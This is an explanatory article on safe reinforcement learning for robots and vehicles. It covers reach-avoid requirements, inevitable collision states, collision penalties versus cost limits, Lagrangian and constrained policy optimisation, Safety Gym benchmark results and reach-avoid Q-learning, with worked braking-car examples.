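# Safe reinforcement learning with obstacles: policies that must reach a goal without ever entering an unsafe set

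## Reaching a goal without touching an obstacle, from every starting state

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning and control engineering that studies machines that learn by trial and error how to act and must also avoid certain situations, such as collisions. In many of its problems, a robot has to reach a goal without touching anything on the way. Control engineers call this a reach-avoid problem. It comes up with warehouse vehicles, drones, walking robots and cars, and is considerably harder when the machine must succeed from every possible starting position, not just a typical one.

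Reinforcement learning itself treats a task as a loop of small time steps. At step $t$ the learner observes the *state* $x_t$, for a vehicle perhaps its position and speed, and applies an *action* $a_t$, such as a braking force. The environment then moves to a new state $x_{t+1}$ and returns a number, the *reward*. The *policy* $\pi$ is the learned rule that picks an action from the current state, and the *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states that the system passes through from a starting state under that policy. In the standard formulation, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lays out, learning means searching for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards,

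$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,r(x_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the expectation runs over the starting states as well as over any randomness in the policy and the environment. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away weighs about 37% of the same reward now.

The usual objective is a sum over time and an average over starting states. The requirement to reach the goal without a collision from every starting state is neither a sum nor an average, and this mismatch causes much of the difficulty.

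### The requirement in symbols

Write $X_0$ for the initial set (the starting states from which the policy has to succeed), $G$ for the goal region and $U$ for the unsafe set, meaning the states that count as failure. A policy meets the reach-avoid requirement if

$$\forall x_0\in X_0\;\;\exists\, t\ge 0:\quad x_t\in G\;\;\text{and}\;\; x_{t'}\notin U\;\text{ for all } t'\le t .$$

The trajectory from every state in the initial set must reach the goal region at some time and stay outside the unsafe set up to that time. There is no deadline, and the arrival time may differ between starting states. Entering the unsafe set before arrival, however briefly, is a failure, even if the trajectory later reaches the goal. The condition does not restrict what happens after arrival.

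The *reach-avoid set* is the set of all states from which some policy can reach the goal without entering the unsafe set. When the dynamics are deterministic, a policy can do this from every starting state exactly when all the starting states lie in the reach-avoid set.

Real systems get pushed about by wind, slippery floors and people, and then no policy may be able to promise success. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, therefore fix a threshold $p$ and look for a policy with

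$$\mathbb{P}_{x_0}\big[\text{the trajectory reaches } G \text{ without entering } U \text{ first}\big]\;\ge\; p\qquad\text{for every } x_0\in X_0 .$$

The subscript on $\mathbb{P}$ means that the starting state is fixed, so the probability is over the disturbances alone. The inequality must hold for each starting state separately. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same event and defines the set of states from which at least one policy achieves probability $p$. Its motivating example is a warehouse vehicle that must reach a loading dock while people walk about unpredictably.

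### A car that touches nothing and cannot be saved

For example, a car drives towards a wall and must stop within 2 m of it. The state is the distance $d$ to the wall and the speed $v$. The car can brake at up to 5 m/s² and can creep forward if it stops more than 2 m away. The unsafe set is contact, $d\le 0$, and the goal region is $0<d\le 2$ with $v=0$.

Under constant braking $b$, a car needs a distance of $v^2/(2b)$ to stop, which here is $v^2/10$, or 10 m at 10 m/s. If the car is 8 m from the wall and moving toward it at 10 m/s, a check on the current state would pass it because it isn't touching anything. But even if it brakes fully from that instant, it hits the wall about 1.1 seconds later at about 4.5 m/s. The car is therefore in a *doomed state*, meaning a state outside the unsafe set from which no policy can avoid entering that set later.

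If the specification's initial set covers distances from 8 to 30 m and speeds up to 10 m/s, no policy can meet the requirement from every state, however long it is trained. The set includes a small region of doomed states, those with $v^2\ge 10d$. The initial set can be shrunk to exclude them, either by starting every car at just over 10 m or more, or by keeping the 8 m minimum and limiting the starting speed at distance $d$ to just under $\sqrt{10d}$, which is about 8.9 m/s at 8 m and 9.5 m/s at 9 m. From every remaining state, a car can reach the goal without touching the obstacle by braking to a stop and then creeping forward.

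Roboticists have long known about such states. *Inevitable collision states* defines them as states from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the system follows, whether the obstacles are fixed or moving. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives an extreme version of the car example, with a vehicle 2 m from a large wall at 100 km/h. At low speeds the region of these states is hardly bigger than the obstacle, but its depth grows with the square of the speed. Its shape can also be quite unlike the obstacle's. In LaValle's example of a small aeroplane that flies into a network of caves with no room to turn, the region may include every state inside the caves, along with every state outside from which the aeroplane can no longer avoid going in. He adds that planners have no practical way to compute this region accurately for general systems.

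A controller that looks only a short way ahead can drive from a state where a crash is avoidable into one where it is not. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) shows this on nearly the same car, with brakes of 10 m/s² and time steps of 0.1 s. The controller plans a few steps ahead, replans at every step, and tries to brake as little as possible. Its only safety rule is that the next $n$ planned states must be free of contact. With a small $n$, it brakes too late and crashes from some starting states where full braking would have prevented the crash. With $n=10$, which is one second ahead, it stays safe from almost every state where any controller could.

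In the same experiments, a learned policy was safe from only a small region of starting states after 10 training iterations. After 10,000, the region had grown close to the theoretical maximum, although the physics had not changed. A crash in simulation alone therefore does not show whether the starting state was hopeless or the policy was still bad.

The boundary also depends on the model. In the update rule that Yang and colleagues use, the car covers each 0.1 s step at the speed it had when the step began. Under that rule, a stop from 10 m/s at 5 m/s² takes 10.5 m, compared with 10 m in continuous time. An initial set that extends to the continuous-time limit would therefore include states from which the car cannot stop in time under the update rule.

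### Every start is a stronger demand than the average start

A policy that always succeeds from 98% of the initial set and always fails from the other 2% has an average success rate of 98% when starting states are spread evenly over the set. It does not meet even the probabilistic version of the requirement with a modest threshold like $p=0.5$, because its probability of success from the bad 2% is zero. A policy that succeeds with probability 0.98 from every starting state does meet the requirement with $p=0.98$, but its average success rate is also 98%, so the average can't be used to distinguish the two policies.

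Some published guarantees average over starting states. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) constrains the probability that an entire trajectory of $K$ steps is safe, which is much stronger than checking single steps. But the starting state is drawn from a distribution, so this probability can be high even if the policy always fails from some rare starting states.

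In the braking car example, an average success rate may hide the fact that no policy can succeed from every starting state. The corner where every policy fails takes up about 0.47% of the original initial set by area. With evenly spread starts, the best possible policy would still succeed 99.5% of the time, and 100 random test runs would miss the corner about 62% of the time.

Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, trained braking policies with their own method and four established ones for 1,600 updates, then ran each policy from the same 15 initial states. The policies from their method and one of the established methods stopped in time from all 15. The other three methods, which control the expected total of safety costs, produced policies that each failed from at least one state. These tests do not prove that the two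 successful policies would also stop in time from the states in between.

Averages also affect training, because a learner gets most of its practice from the most common starting states. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driving policy trained on evenly sampled weather. Driving in snow is harder than driving in sunshine, so with equal practice in both, the policy performs worse in snow, including in snow it could have handled.

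Training against the worst starting state instead of the average one works only if a crash can be avoided from every start. If even one start is doomed, meaning that every policy crashes from it, all policies have the same worst case and the learner has nothing to improve. In the driving example, an adversary that picks the conditions would always pick an extreme snowstorm at high speed, and the policy would never learn to drive in good weather. The designer cannot remove the doomed starts beforehand, because finding them is as hard as the original problem.

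Feasibility-Guided Exploration, a method by So and colleagues, instead searches for the largest subset of starts from which some policy stays safe, and trains the policy for that subset at the same time. When the dynamics are deterministic, one safe run proves that a policy can stay safe from that start, but a crash does not prove that no policy can. A classifier learns from these one-sided labels which starts count as solved. Training then mixes ordinary starts with starts that the classifier still marks as unsolved and solved starts on which the current policy has become weak. In one of the driving tasks, the car could stay safe from a few very rare starts only by overtaking through a tight gap. The method used these starts in many more training runs than a rival method that also reshapes the training starts, and it learned the manoeuvre, while the rival crashed.

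In simulated tasks, So and colleagues report over 50% more coverage of the difficult starts than the best earlier method. This is a real improvement, but the evidence comes from test runs rather than a proof. They count a start as savable only if at least one of the tested methods kept the system safe from there, so the coverage figure leaves out starts where every method failed. Their convergence theory relies on conditions that neural networks may not satisfy. The tasks also require only avoiding failure, not reaching a goal.

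### Avoiding, arriving and staying

Avoiding obstacles forever, reaching the goal safely, and reaching the goal and then staying there are different tasks, and a policy that is perfect at one can be useless at another.

If the car only has to avoid the wall for ever, it can park 30 m away. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* that a robot can usually stay safe by not moving. The relevant concept for avoidance alone is a control-invariant set, a set of states that some admissible policy can keep the system inside for ever. A barrier function is one tool for keeping a system in such a set.

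Reach-avoid adds the requirement to reach the goal but drops all requirements after that. This was harmless in the example so far because the goal region contains only states in which the car is at rest. If the goal were instead "within 2 m of the wall, at any speed", a car that crossed the 2 m line at 6 m/s would satisfy reach-avoid, even though it needs 3.6 m to stop and would then hit the wall.

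*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems* (Chenevert, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses this failure, in which a vehicle enters its target too fast to remain there. In a *reach-avoid-stay* task, the system must always keep out of the unsafe set, and from some moment on it must remain in the goal region. The paper also requires this under every bounded disturbance, as if an opponent chose the disturbances.

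Chenevert and colleagues reduce the harder task to an ordinary reach-avoid problem. They first compute the part of the goal region in which some policy can hold the system forever. In the loosened car problem, this part consists of the states within 2 m of the wall from which the car can still brake in time, so its speed at the 2 m line must be below about 4.5 m/s. They then solve a reach-avoid problem with that smaller region as the goal, and switch to the holding policy on arrival. They prove that, without training error, this method finds every state from which the full task is possible. In practice, it helps to specify a goal region in which the system can remain, because solving the reach-avoid problem is then enough.

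### Why two separate answers do not combine

Hsu and colleagues explain why we can't find the states that can reach the goal safely by taking the overlap between the states that can reach the goal and the states that can stay safe for ever. The overlap includes some states that can't reach the goal safely and leaves out some that can.

The overlap can contain states from which one policy reaches the goal and another stays safe, but no single policy does both. LaValle describes a car that is in a dead-end alley and cannot back out. It can stay safe by stopping. If the goal lies behind the end wall, the car can also reach it in a calculation that ignores obstacles, by driving through the wall. The car's state is therefore in the overlap, even though the car has no safe way to the goal.

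The overlap can also leave out states that belong. With the loosened goal, a car 5 m from the wall at 8 m/s needs 6.4 m to stop. It cannot avoid hitting the wall, so its state is not among those that stay safe forever. Yet it crosses the 2 m line before it hits the wall, so it meets the reach-avoid requirement. This is undesirable for a wall, but Hsu and colleagues describe a case where it is what the designer wants. A self-driving car must not enter an intersection until it has reached a point where any conflicting traffic can see it. After that it may enter, so it meets the requirement even if it cannot stay out of the intersection forever.

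In both cases, the error comes from choosing one sequence of actions to reach the goal and another to avoid the obstacle, when the car can follow only one. Hsu and colleagues therefore compute the reach-avoid set directly, using a single value function whose sign shows whether a state is in the set.

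## Collision penalties and cost limits

Most safe reinforcement learning keeps the usual expected sum of rewards instead of computing the reach-avoid set. It accounts for collisions either by subtracting a penalty for them or by capping a second sum that counts them. Both approaches are popular largely because existing learning algorithms need few changes to handle them.

Let the cost $c_t$ be 1 if the system is in the unsafe set at step $t$, and 0 otherwise. With a penalty $p$ for each unsafe step, the learner maximises

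$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,(r_t-p\,c_t)\Big].$$

The alternative is a *constrained Markov decision process*, which keeps reward and cost apart:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}c_t\Big]\le d .$$

Here $d$ is the cost limit. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for a limit over a penalty because a designer can say in advance how much unsafe behaviour is tolerable, but cannot work out before training which penalty will produce that amount. If the penalty is too small, the policy is unsafe, and if it is too large, the learner may learn nothing.

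The right penalty weight also varies a lot between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000. The largest weight at which the learner kept over 75% of its penalty-free return was 1 in a small grid world, 10 for a simulated car and 30 for a simpler robot.

### Training under a cost limit

The *Lagrangian method* turns the limit back into a penalty, but adjusts the size of the penalty during training. It introduces a multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$ and looks for

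$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_\pi\;\; J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

In practice the algorithm alternates between the two variables. It runs the current policy and records rewards and costs. From these it trains two *critics*, networks that estimate the future reward and the future cost of an action in a given state. It then changes the policy to raise the first estimate minus $\lambda$ times the second, and finally updates the multiplier by

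$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_C-d)\big),$$

where $\hat J_C$ is the measured cost and $\eta$ is a step size. With a limit of 25, a measured cost of 60 and $\eta=0.01$, the multiplier goes up by 0.35. If the cost later drops to 10, the multiplier comes down by 0.15. *SGPC* (2026) lists the common versions, such as PPO-Lag and SAC-Lag, which add this loop to the standard learning algorithms PPO and SAC.

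The multiplier tends to overshoot. It grows as long as the cost is above the limit, so it is largest when the cost has just fallen to the limit, and it keeps pushing the cost down. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this update as what control engineers call integral control. They damped the swings by adding a term for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. The plain update and Stooke and colleagues' version are special cases of this method.

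*Constrained policy optimisation* tries to keep every intermediate policy near the limit, and not only the final one. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, start each update from the current policy $\pi_k$ and measure its expected cost. They then estimate two *advantages*. $A(s,a)$ is how much more future reward action $a$ brings in state $s$ than the policy's usual choice there, and $A_C(s,a)$ is the same for cost. The next policy solves

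$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\,[A(s,a)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\,[A_C(s,a)]\le d,\qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta .$$

The left side of the first constraint estimates the new policy's cost from states that the old policy visited, so it is accurate only for small policy changes. The second constraint therefore keeps the new policy close to the old one by limiting $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which measures how much their action probabilities differ on average.

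Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's expected cost is at most

$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action. This guarantee can be very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\epsilon_C=0.1$, the allowance on top of $d$ is about 140. The discounted cost of a policy that is unsafe at every single step is only 100.

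### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common test for these methods. It is a suite of simulated robots that move to goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. The layout changes at random in every run. Ray and colleagues trained the methods on all 18 constrained environments, with three random seeds each. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, and the limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per run.

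| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 |

Both columns are relative to PPO without a cost limit. TRPO is another standard learning algorithm. Constrained policy optimisation, the method with the theorem, removed only about 40% of the excess cost, which Ray and colleagues attribute to approximation errors in the update. The Lagrangian methods brought the cost close to the limit but lost at least two thirds of the reward, and almost all of it with the four-legged robot.

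*GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark, again found Lagrangian methods the safest overall, followed by variants of constrained policy optimisation. They still dominated safe learning without a model of the environment, according to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025). Lagrangian methods have been extended many times since Safety Gym, but no single successor has replaced them.

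A policy can succeed on Safety Gym and still violate the reach-avoid requirement in every run. Contact does not end a run, and a robot that spent 25 steps inside a hazard each time would be within the limit. The robot also gets a new goal each time it reaches one, so a high reward means that it reached many goals, though it may have reached some of them after a collision.

### Three sums that hide a collision

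Suppose a short route pays 10 on arrival but carries a 5% risk of a collision that ends the run with no payment. A safe route pays 8. With a penalty $p$ for the collision, the short route is worth

$$0.95\times 10-0.05\,p=9.5-0.05\,p,$$

which is more than 8 whenever $p$ is below 30. A designer who picks a penalty of 20, twice the reward for arriving, gets a policy that takes the risky route every time. That policy is not a training failure, because it is optimal for the stated objective.

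The threshold rises as the risk falls. It is 190 at a 1% risk and 1,990 at 0.1%, so under any fixed penalty the optimal policy still takes the risky route if the risk is small enough. The threshold also depends on the starting state. Where the safe detour is longer and yields a return of only 4, the threshold at 5% risk is 110, so a penalty of 50 would produce safe behaviour from the first start and risky behaviour from the second.

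A cost limit has a different weakness in that it can't distinguish frequent short collisions from rare long ones. Suppose one policy touches an obstacle for exactly one step in every run, while another has no contact in 99% of runs and 100 unsafe steps in the remaining 1%. Without discounting, both have an expected cost of 1, so any cost limit accepts both or rejects both, even though the first fails the reach-avoid task in every run and the second in only 1% of runs. The probability of a collision can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a limit below 1 also limits how often collisions occur, but the limit of 25 in Safety Gym gives no useful bound.

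Oh's *Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses two cost distributions with the same mean to motivate a limit on *conditional value at risk*, the average cost over the worst few per cent of runs. This limit helps if failure means a very large total cost, but not if it means any contact at all. Over the worst 1% of runs, the policy that always touches the obstacle has an average cost of 1, while the policy that rarely touches it has an average cost of 100. The measure therefore ranks the policy that always makes contact as safer, which is wrong for a reach-avoid task.

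Measured costs can be lopsided in the same way. *Saute RL* (2022) compares several methods during training on a Safety Gym-style car task. The method that limits conditional value at risk had a mean cost of 1.02, and at least 90% of its runs had no cost, but its 99th percentile was 39. Stooke and colleagues' method had a lower mean cost than the plain Lagrangian method (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th percentile (83 against 64).

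Sauté itself, which adds the remaining cost budget to the state that the policy observes, did far better, with a mean cost of 0.22 and a 99th percentile of 0. Still, since at most 1% of its runs incurred any cost, those runs must have averaged at least 22.

Limits on single steps run into a third problem. A collision risk of 0.1% per step looks small, but if the steps are independent and a run lasts 500 of them, the risk over the whole run is

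$$1-0.999^{500}\approx 39\%.$$

If steps were independent, the risk per step would have to be about 0.002% to keep the risk for the run at 1%. Steps are rarely independent, so the risk per step alone doesn't determine the risk for the run. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, the risk for the run could be anywhere from 0.1%, if the same few runs are unsafe at every step, to 50%, if each unsafe run has only one unsafe step.

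Some safety rules cannot be checked one state at a time, so some methods assess the whole trajectory. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) give the example of a limit on a vehicle's average speed over a period of time. They label trajectories as safe or unsafe and use sampled runs to bound the probability of a violation from above and below.

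### How far a better sum can go

Much of this criticism depends on how the designer sets up the cost. If a run ends at first contact and costs are undiscounted, its total cost is 1 if it collides and 0 otherwise. The expected cost then equals the probability of a collision, so a cost limit of 0.01 means a collision risk of at most 1%. This setup rules out both the example with 100 unsafe steps and the confusion between steps and runs. If the reward is also undiscounted, with 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is the probability of reaching the goal without a collision.

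Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that, for systems without randomness, some finite penalty is always enough to make the best policy for the penalised problem also the best among all policies that never fail. The result assumes an upper bound $T$ on how many steps any policy can delay failure once it is unavoidable. Larger penalties also work, and they do not change the optimal behaviour from states where failure can still be avoided.

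The proof compares the two kinds of state. From a savable state, a safe policy never pays the penalty. From a doomed state, every policy pays it within $T$ steps, so discounting shrinks it to no less than $p\gamma^{T}$. Raising $p$ therefore lowers the value of every doomed state without limit, while the value of a safe policy from a savable state stays where it was. Once the gap is large enough, an optimal policy never steps from a savable state into a doomed one. In discrete time, any penalty above

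$$p^{\star}=\frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\Delta}{\gamma}-V_{\min}\right]$$

is enough. Here $R$ is the largest reward available in a doomed state, and $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value that the best safe policy has from any savable state. $\Delta$ is the largest reward for a step that leaves the savable states or starts outside them, minus the smallest reward for a step that stays among them.

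In the braking car example, with steps of 0.1 s and speeds up to 10 m/s, full braking stops the car within 20 steps, so a car that can no longer avoid the wall hits it within 20 steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, a penalty of about 25 is always enough. This result is consistent with the two-route example because Massiani and colleagues assume that the state and the action determine what happens next, whereas in the two-route example chance decides whether the short route ends in a collision.

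The theorem also suits a requirement that covers every starting state. When no risk is allowed, the optimal policy does not depend on how likely each starting state is, so it avoids the unsafe set from rare starts as well as common ones, wherever avoidance is possible. The theorem covers only avoidance, so the reward must still make reaching the goal better than stopping safely short of it.

### What remains open

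The sufficient penalty grows exponentially with the time to failure. In the same calculation, if a policy could delay a crash for 500 steps instead of 20, the sufficient penalty would rise from 25 to about 15,300. Massiani and colleagues give the example of a robot that can fall off a shelf and earns reward while it falls. With their discounting, the smallest penalty that keeps it on the shelf is about 4.4 if the fall takes one time unit and about 295 if it takes five. They suggest penalising the earliest recognisable sign of failure instead of the final crash.

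Hand-designed rewards also raise the penalty needed. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. With a reward of 1 at the target orbit and 0 elsewhere, any positive penalty was enough to keep it safe. When they rewarded the satellite for being near the right distance at any speed, the required penalty was 111, because some doomed states now earned reward. When they subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use, it was 136. Engineers often add such terms to speed up learning, but they usually don't know the doomed states well enough to compute the new required penalty.

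Discounting weakens the link between cost and collision probability. With $\gamma=0.99$, a collision at step 500 has a discounted cost of only 0.0066, so a policy that crashes at that step in every run would satisfy a cost limit of 0.01. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 removes the distortion, but many learning algorithms rely on discounting for their value estimates to converge.

When some risk is unavoidable, a penalty may not bring it to the permitted level. Massiani and colleagues give an example with a choice between staying put, which earns nothing, and leaving, which earns 1 and then leads to failure. Under their risk limit, the best policy leaves 10% of the time. But the optimal policy always leaves if the penalty is below 10 and never leaves if it is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of staying and leaving is equally good, including those that break the limit. A Lagrangian method can therefore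 find the correct multiplier and still return a policy that is too risky.

Ending a run at first contact also means that a learner that crashes early gets little experience of what lies beyond the obstacle. If every remaining step carries a penalty, crashing early may even give the lowest total penalty. Later in training, as Hao and colleagues note, violations become rare, so the learner receives little safety signal.

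They replace the expected cost with a measure built on $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{N}]$, where $N$ is the step of the first violation, so later violations in the same run add nothing. For deterministic policies and dynamics, this expectation is zero exactly when the trajectory stays safe forever. They then grade violations by severity so the learner can distinguish slight violations from serious ones. In their full method, this signal gives a direction for reducing risk, which they combine with the direction for raising reward.

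Most of these repairs still average over starting states, so a 1% limit on the collision probability allows a policy that always crashes from a few starts. A limit of exactly zero would rule this out, except for starts that have zero probability, but no finite number of test runs can confirm that the expected cost is zero. The limit can instead be imposed at each state separately, with a multiplier for each. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents these multipliers with a network. Massiani and colleagues warn that their own proof no longer holds once a neural network represents the values, because changing the value of a state where a collision is unavoidable can then change the value of a state where it is avoidable.

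### Penalising proximity

A collision penalty is the same at 1 mm from an obstacle as at 10 cm, namely zero. If longer paths cost more, the best policy passes as close as it can. Zivi Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, tested a remedy on a simulated robot arm that must reach past two pillars it cannot observe. The remedy is an extra penalty that starts 8 cm from a pillar's surface. At a distance $x$ from the surface, it is proportional to

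$$\Big(\frac{8-x}{8}\Big)^2\quad\text{for } 0\le x<8\text{ cm},$$

and it is zero further out. Roboticists call such a function a potential field.

All policies trained with pillars of 3 cm radius. At that size, policies with the extra term reached the goal without a collision in 94.3% of runs, compared with 92.5% for policies without it. But their average closest distance to a pillar was 47.9 mm with the term and 9.6 mm without it. With test pillars of 5.5 cm radius, the success rate was 89.4% with the term and 9.5% without it.

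A larger collision penalty did not have the same effect. Clearance hardly changed when the penalty was 25 times the original. At 50 times, clearance rose to 17.3 mm on average, but only 2 of 10 training runs produced a policy that still succeeded at least half the time with the widest pillars, compared with all 30 runs that used the potential field. Zivi Hao let the arm pass through the pillars and continue because, in early trials that ended at contact, the policy without the field collided in every training run.

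The field makes paths about 19% longer and gives a fixed margin that doesn't adapt to the pillar. It also deliberately changes the optimal policy, so the designer has to choose the field's width and strength as well as the collision penalty. Even at the training size, about one run in 18 failed. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proposes getting clearance without a hand-drawn margin by adding a bonus for keeping the choice of actions random, which favours states that leave many safe actions open. In the paper's experiments, this made policies more robust to noise in their actions. The paper also proves that failure penalties can approximate the version with hard constraints as closely as desired.

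### The point particle under two thin obstacles

Hsu and colleagues compared a sum of costs with their own reach-avoid objective on a task simple enough to check by geometry. A particle moves upward at constant speed and can only drift left, drift right or go straight. It must reach a target box without touching three obstacle boxes or leaving a rectangular area. The learner that minimises the sum gets a cost of −1 for a step into the target, $\rho$ for a step into an obstacle or out of the area, and 0 otherwise. Its discount factor was 0.95. Both learners used the same kind of neural network and 400,000 updates. Hsu and colleagues repeated the training 50 times and tested each policy from 1,281 starting positions.

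On this first map, the sum gave a reasonable result only with the larger of two penalties. With $\rho=0.1$, learning was much slower than with the reach-avoid objective. With $\rho=1$, the policy succeeded from most of the right starting positions, but its paths often ran close to the obstacles, and its final success rate was somewhat lower than the reach-avoid learner's.

They then built a second map with two thin obstacles below a single target. At first, a run ended only when the particle hit the outer boundary, so it could cross an obstacle, incur a penalty for the few steps inside, and continue. Under this rule, the sum learner's policy was correct only from positions near the target. The relative sizes of the collision penalty and the gain at the target may explain part of this. If the particle crosses an obstacle in one step with $\rho=1$, reaches the target ten steps later and spends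 ten steps inside it, the discounted gain is about 4.8, well above the penalty.

Hsu and colleagues next ended each training run at the first collision, so that a particle that hit an obstacle could no longer collect the reward. The policy improved, especially towards the sides of the map, but it still steered into the obstacles from directly below them in the middle. They tentatively suggest that the value changes abruptly at the top edge of each obstacle, so the benefit of reaching the target hardly spreads to the positions below. From there, the learner has to find a detour around the side before it gets any benefit.

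The reach-avoid learner was correct almost everywhere on the same map, except at some positions near the upper edge of the reach-avoid set. The comparison is not perfectly even, because that learner used a discount factor of 0.9999 and the sum learner used 0.95. At 0.95, a reward 60 steps away keeps less than 5% of its value, so some of the sum learner's trouble under the obstacles may come from heavier discounting rather than the sum itself.

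## Reach-avoid Q-learning

Hsu and colleagues, whose reach-avoid learner coped with the two thin obstacles, score each run by a single number, set by its worst moment on the way to the goal, rather than by a sum of costs. They adapt *Q-learning*, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to minimize this number. It is negative if the run reaches the goal without a collision and positive otherwise.

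### Scoring a run by its worst moment

The score uses two *margin functions*. The target margin $l(s)$ is negative in the goal region and positive elsewhere. The safety margin $g(s)$ is positive in the unsafe set and negative elsewhere. Distances are a natural choice, with $l$ as the distance still to go and $-g$ as the clearance from the nearest obstacle. The payoff of a run through the states $s_0,s_1,\dots$ is

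$$\min_{\tau\ge 0}\;\max\Big\{\,l(s_\tau),\;\max_{\kappa\le\tau} g(s_\kappa)\Big\}.$$

Each possible stopping step $\tau$ has a value equal to the larger of the target margin at $\tau$ and the worst safety margin up to $\tau$. The payoff is the smallest of these values.

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor towards a goal three cells away. The target margin is 2.5 at the start, then 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 at the goal, and the safety margin is −1 throughout. The best moment to stop is at the goal, so the payoff is −0.5. If there is an obstacle in the last cell before the goal, with $g=0.2$ there, the robot can drive through it and still arrive, but the payoff is 0.2 because reaching the goal afterwards cannot bring the maximum back below zero. If the payoff were a sum of rewards, a large enough reward for arriving would outweigh the contact.

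The value function $V(s)$ is the smallest payoff that any policy can achieve from $s$. If the run stops at once, the payoff is $\max\{l(s),g(s)\}$. If it continues to a next state $s'$, the payoff is the larger of $g(s)$ and whatever follows from $s'$. Taking the better of these two options and simplifying gives

$$V(s)=\max\Big\{g(s),\;\min\big\{l(s),\;\min_{u}V(s'_u)\big\}\Big\},$$

where $s'_u$ is the state that action $u$ leads to. Equations of this kind, which tie the value of a state to the values of its successors, are *Bellman equations*. The reach-avoid set consists of the states with $V(s)\le 0$.

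The idea comes from *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, a part of control theory that computes such value functions in continuous time by solving a partial differential equation. The usual solvers store a value at every point of a grid over the state space, which limits them to about five state variables, according to Hsu and colleagues. With 100 grid points per variable, the grid has 10 billion points for five variables and a trillion for six.

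Bansal and Tomlin's DeepReach avoids the grid by training a neural network to satisfy the differential equation at sampled points. This approach requires the equations of motion. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) reports that the nested minimum and maximum leave almost no training signal far from the boundary of the set. It adds example values from a short-term planner to learn a spacecraft docking task. *RA-PI-DeepONet* (2026) trains one network that takes the obstacle layout as an input, so the equation doesn't have to be solved again whenever the obstacles move. Q-learning needs only sampled transitions from one state to the next, without a grid or the equations of motion.

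### Why the equation needs a discount

Q-learning starts from a guess and repeatedly replaces it with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. This is sure to converge if the update is a *contraction*, meaning that every pass brings any two guesses closer together by a fixed factor. The update from the plain reach-avoid equation is not a contraction, because its minimum and maximum can leave the difference between two guesses unchanged, though they never enlarge it.

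The result can be a false solution. Suppose the robot breaks down three cells from the goal and can only stand still. The true value of its state is 2.5, but the equation for that state, $V=\max\{-1,\min\{2.5,V\}\}$, holds for any number between −1 and 2.5. A learner that starts from −0.7 would keep that value, which wrongly indicates that the robot can reach the goal. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) constructs such a wrong solution for a simple one-dimensional system.

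Hsu and colleagues restore contraction with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1:

$$V_\gamma(s)=(1-\gamma)\max\{l(s),g(s)\}+\gamma\max\Big\{g(s),\min\big\{l(s),\min_u V_\gamma(s'_u)\big\}\Big\}.$$

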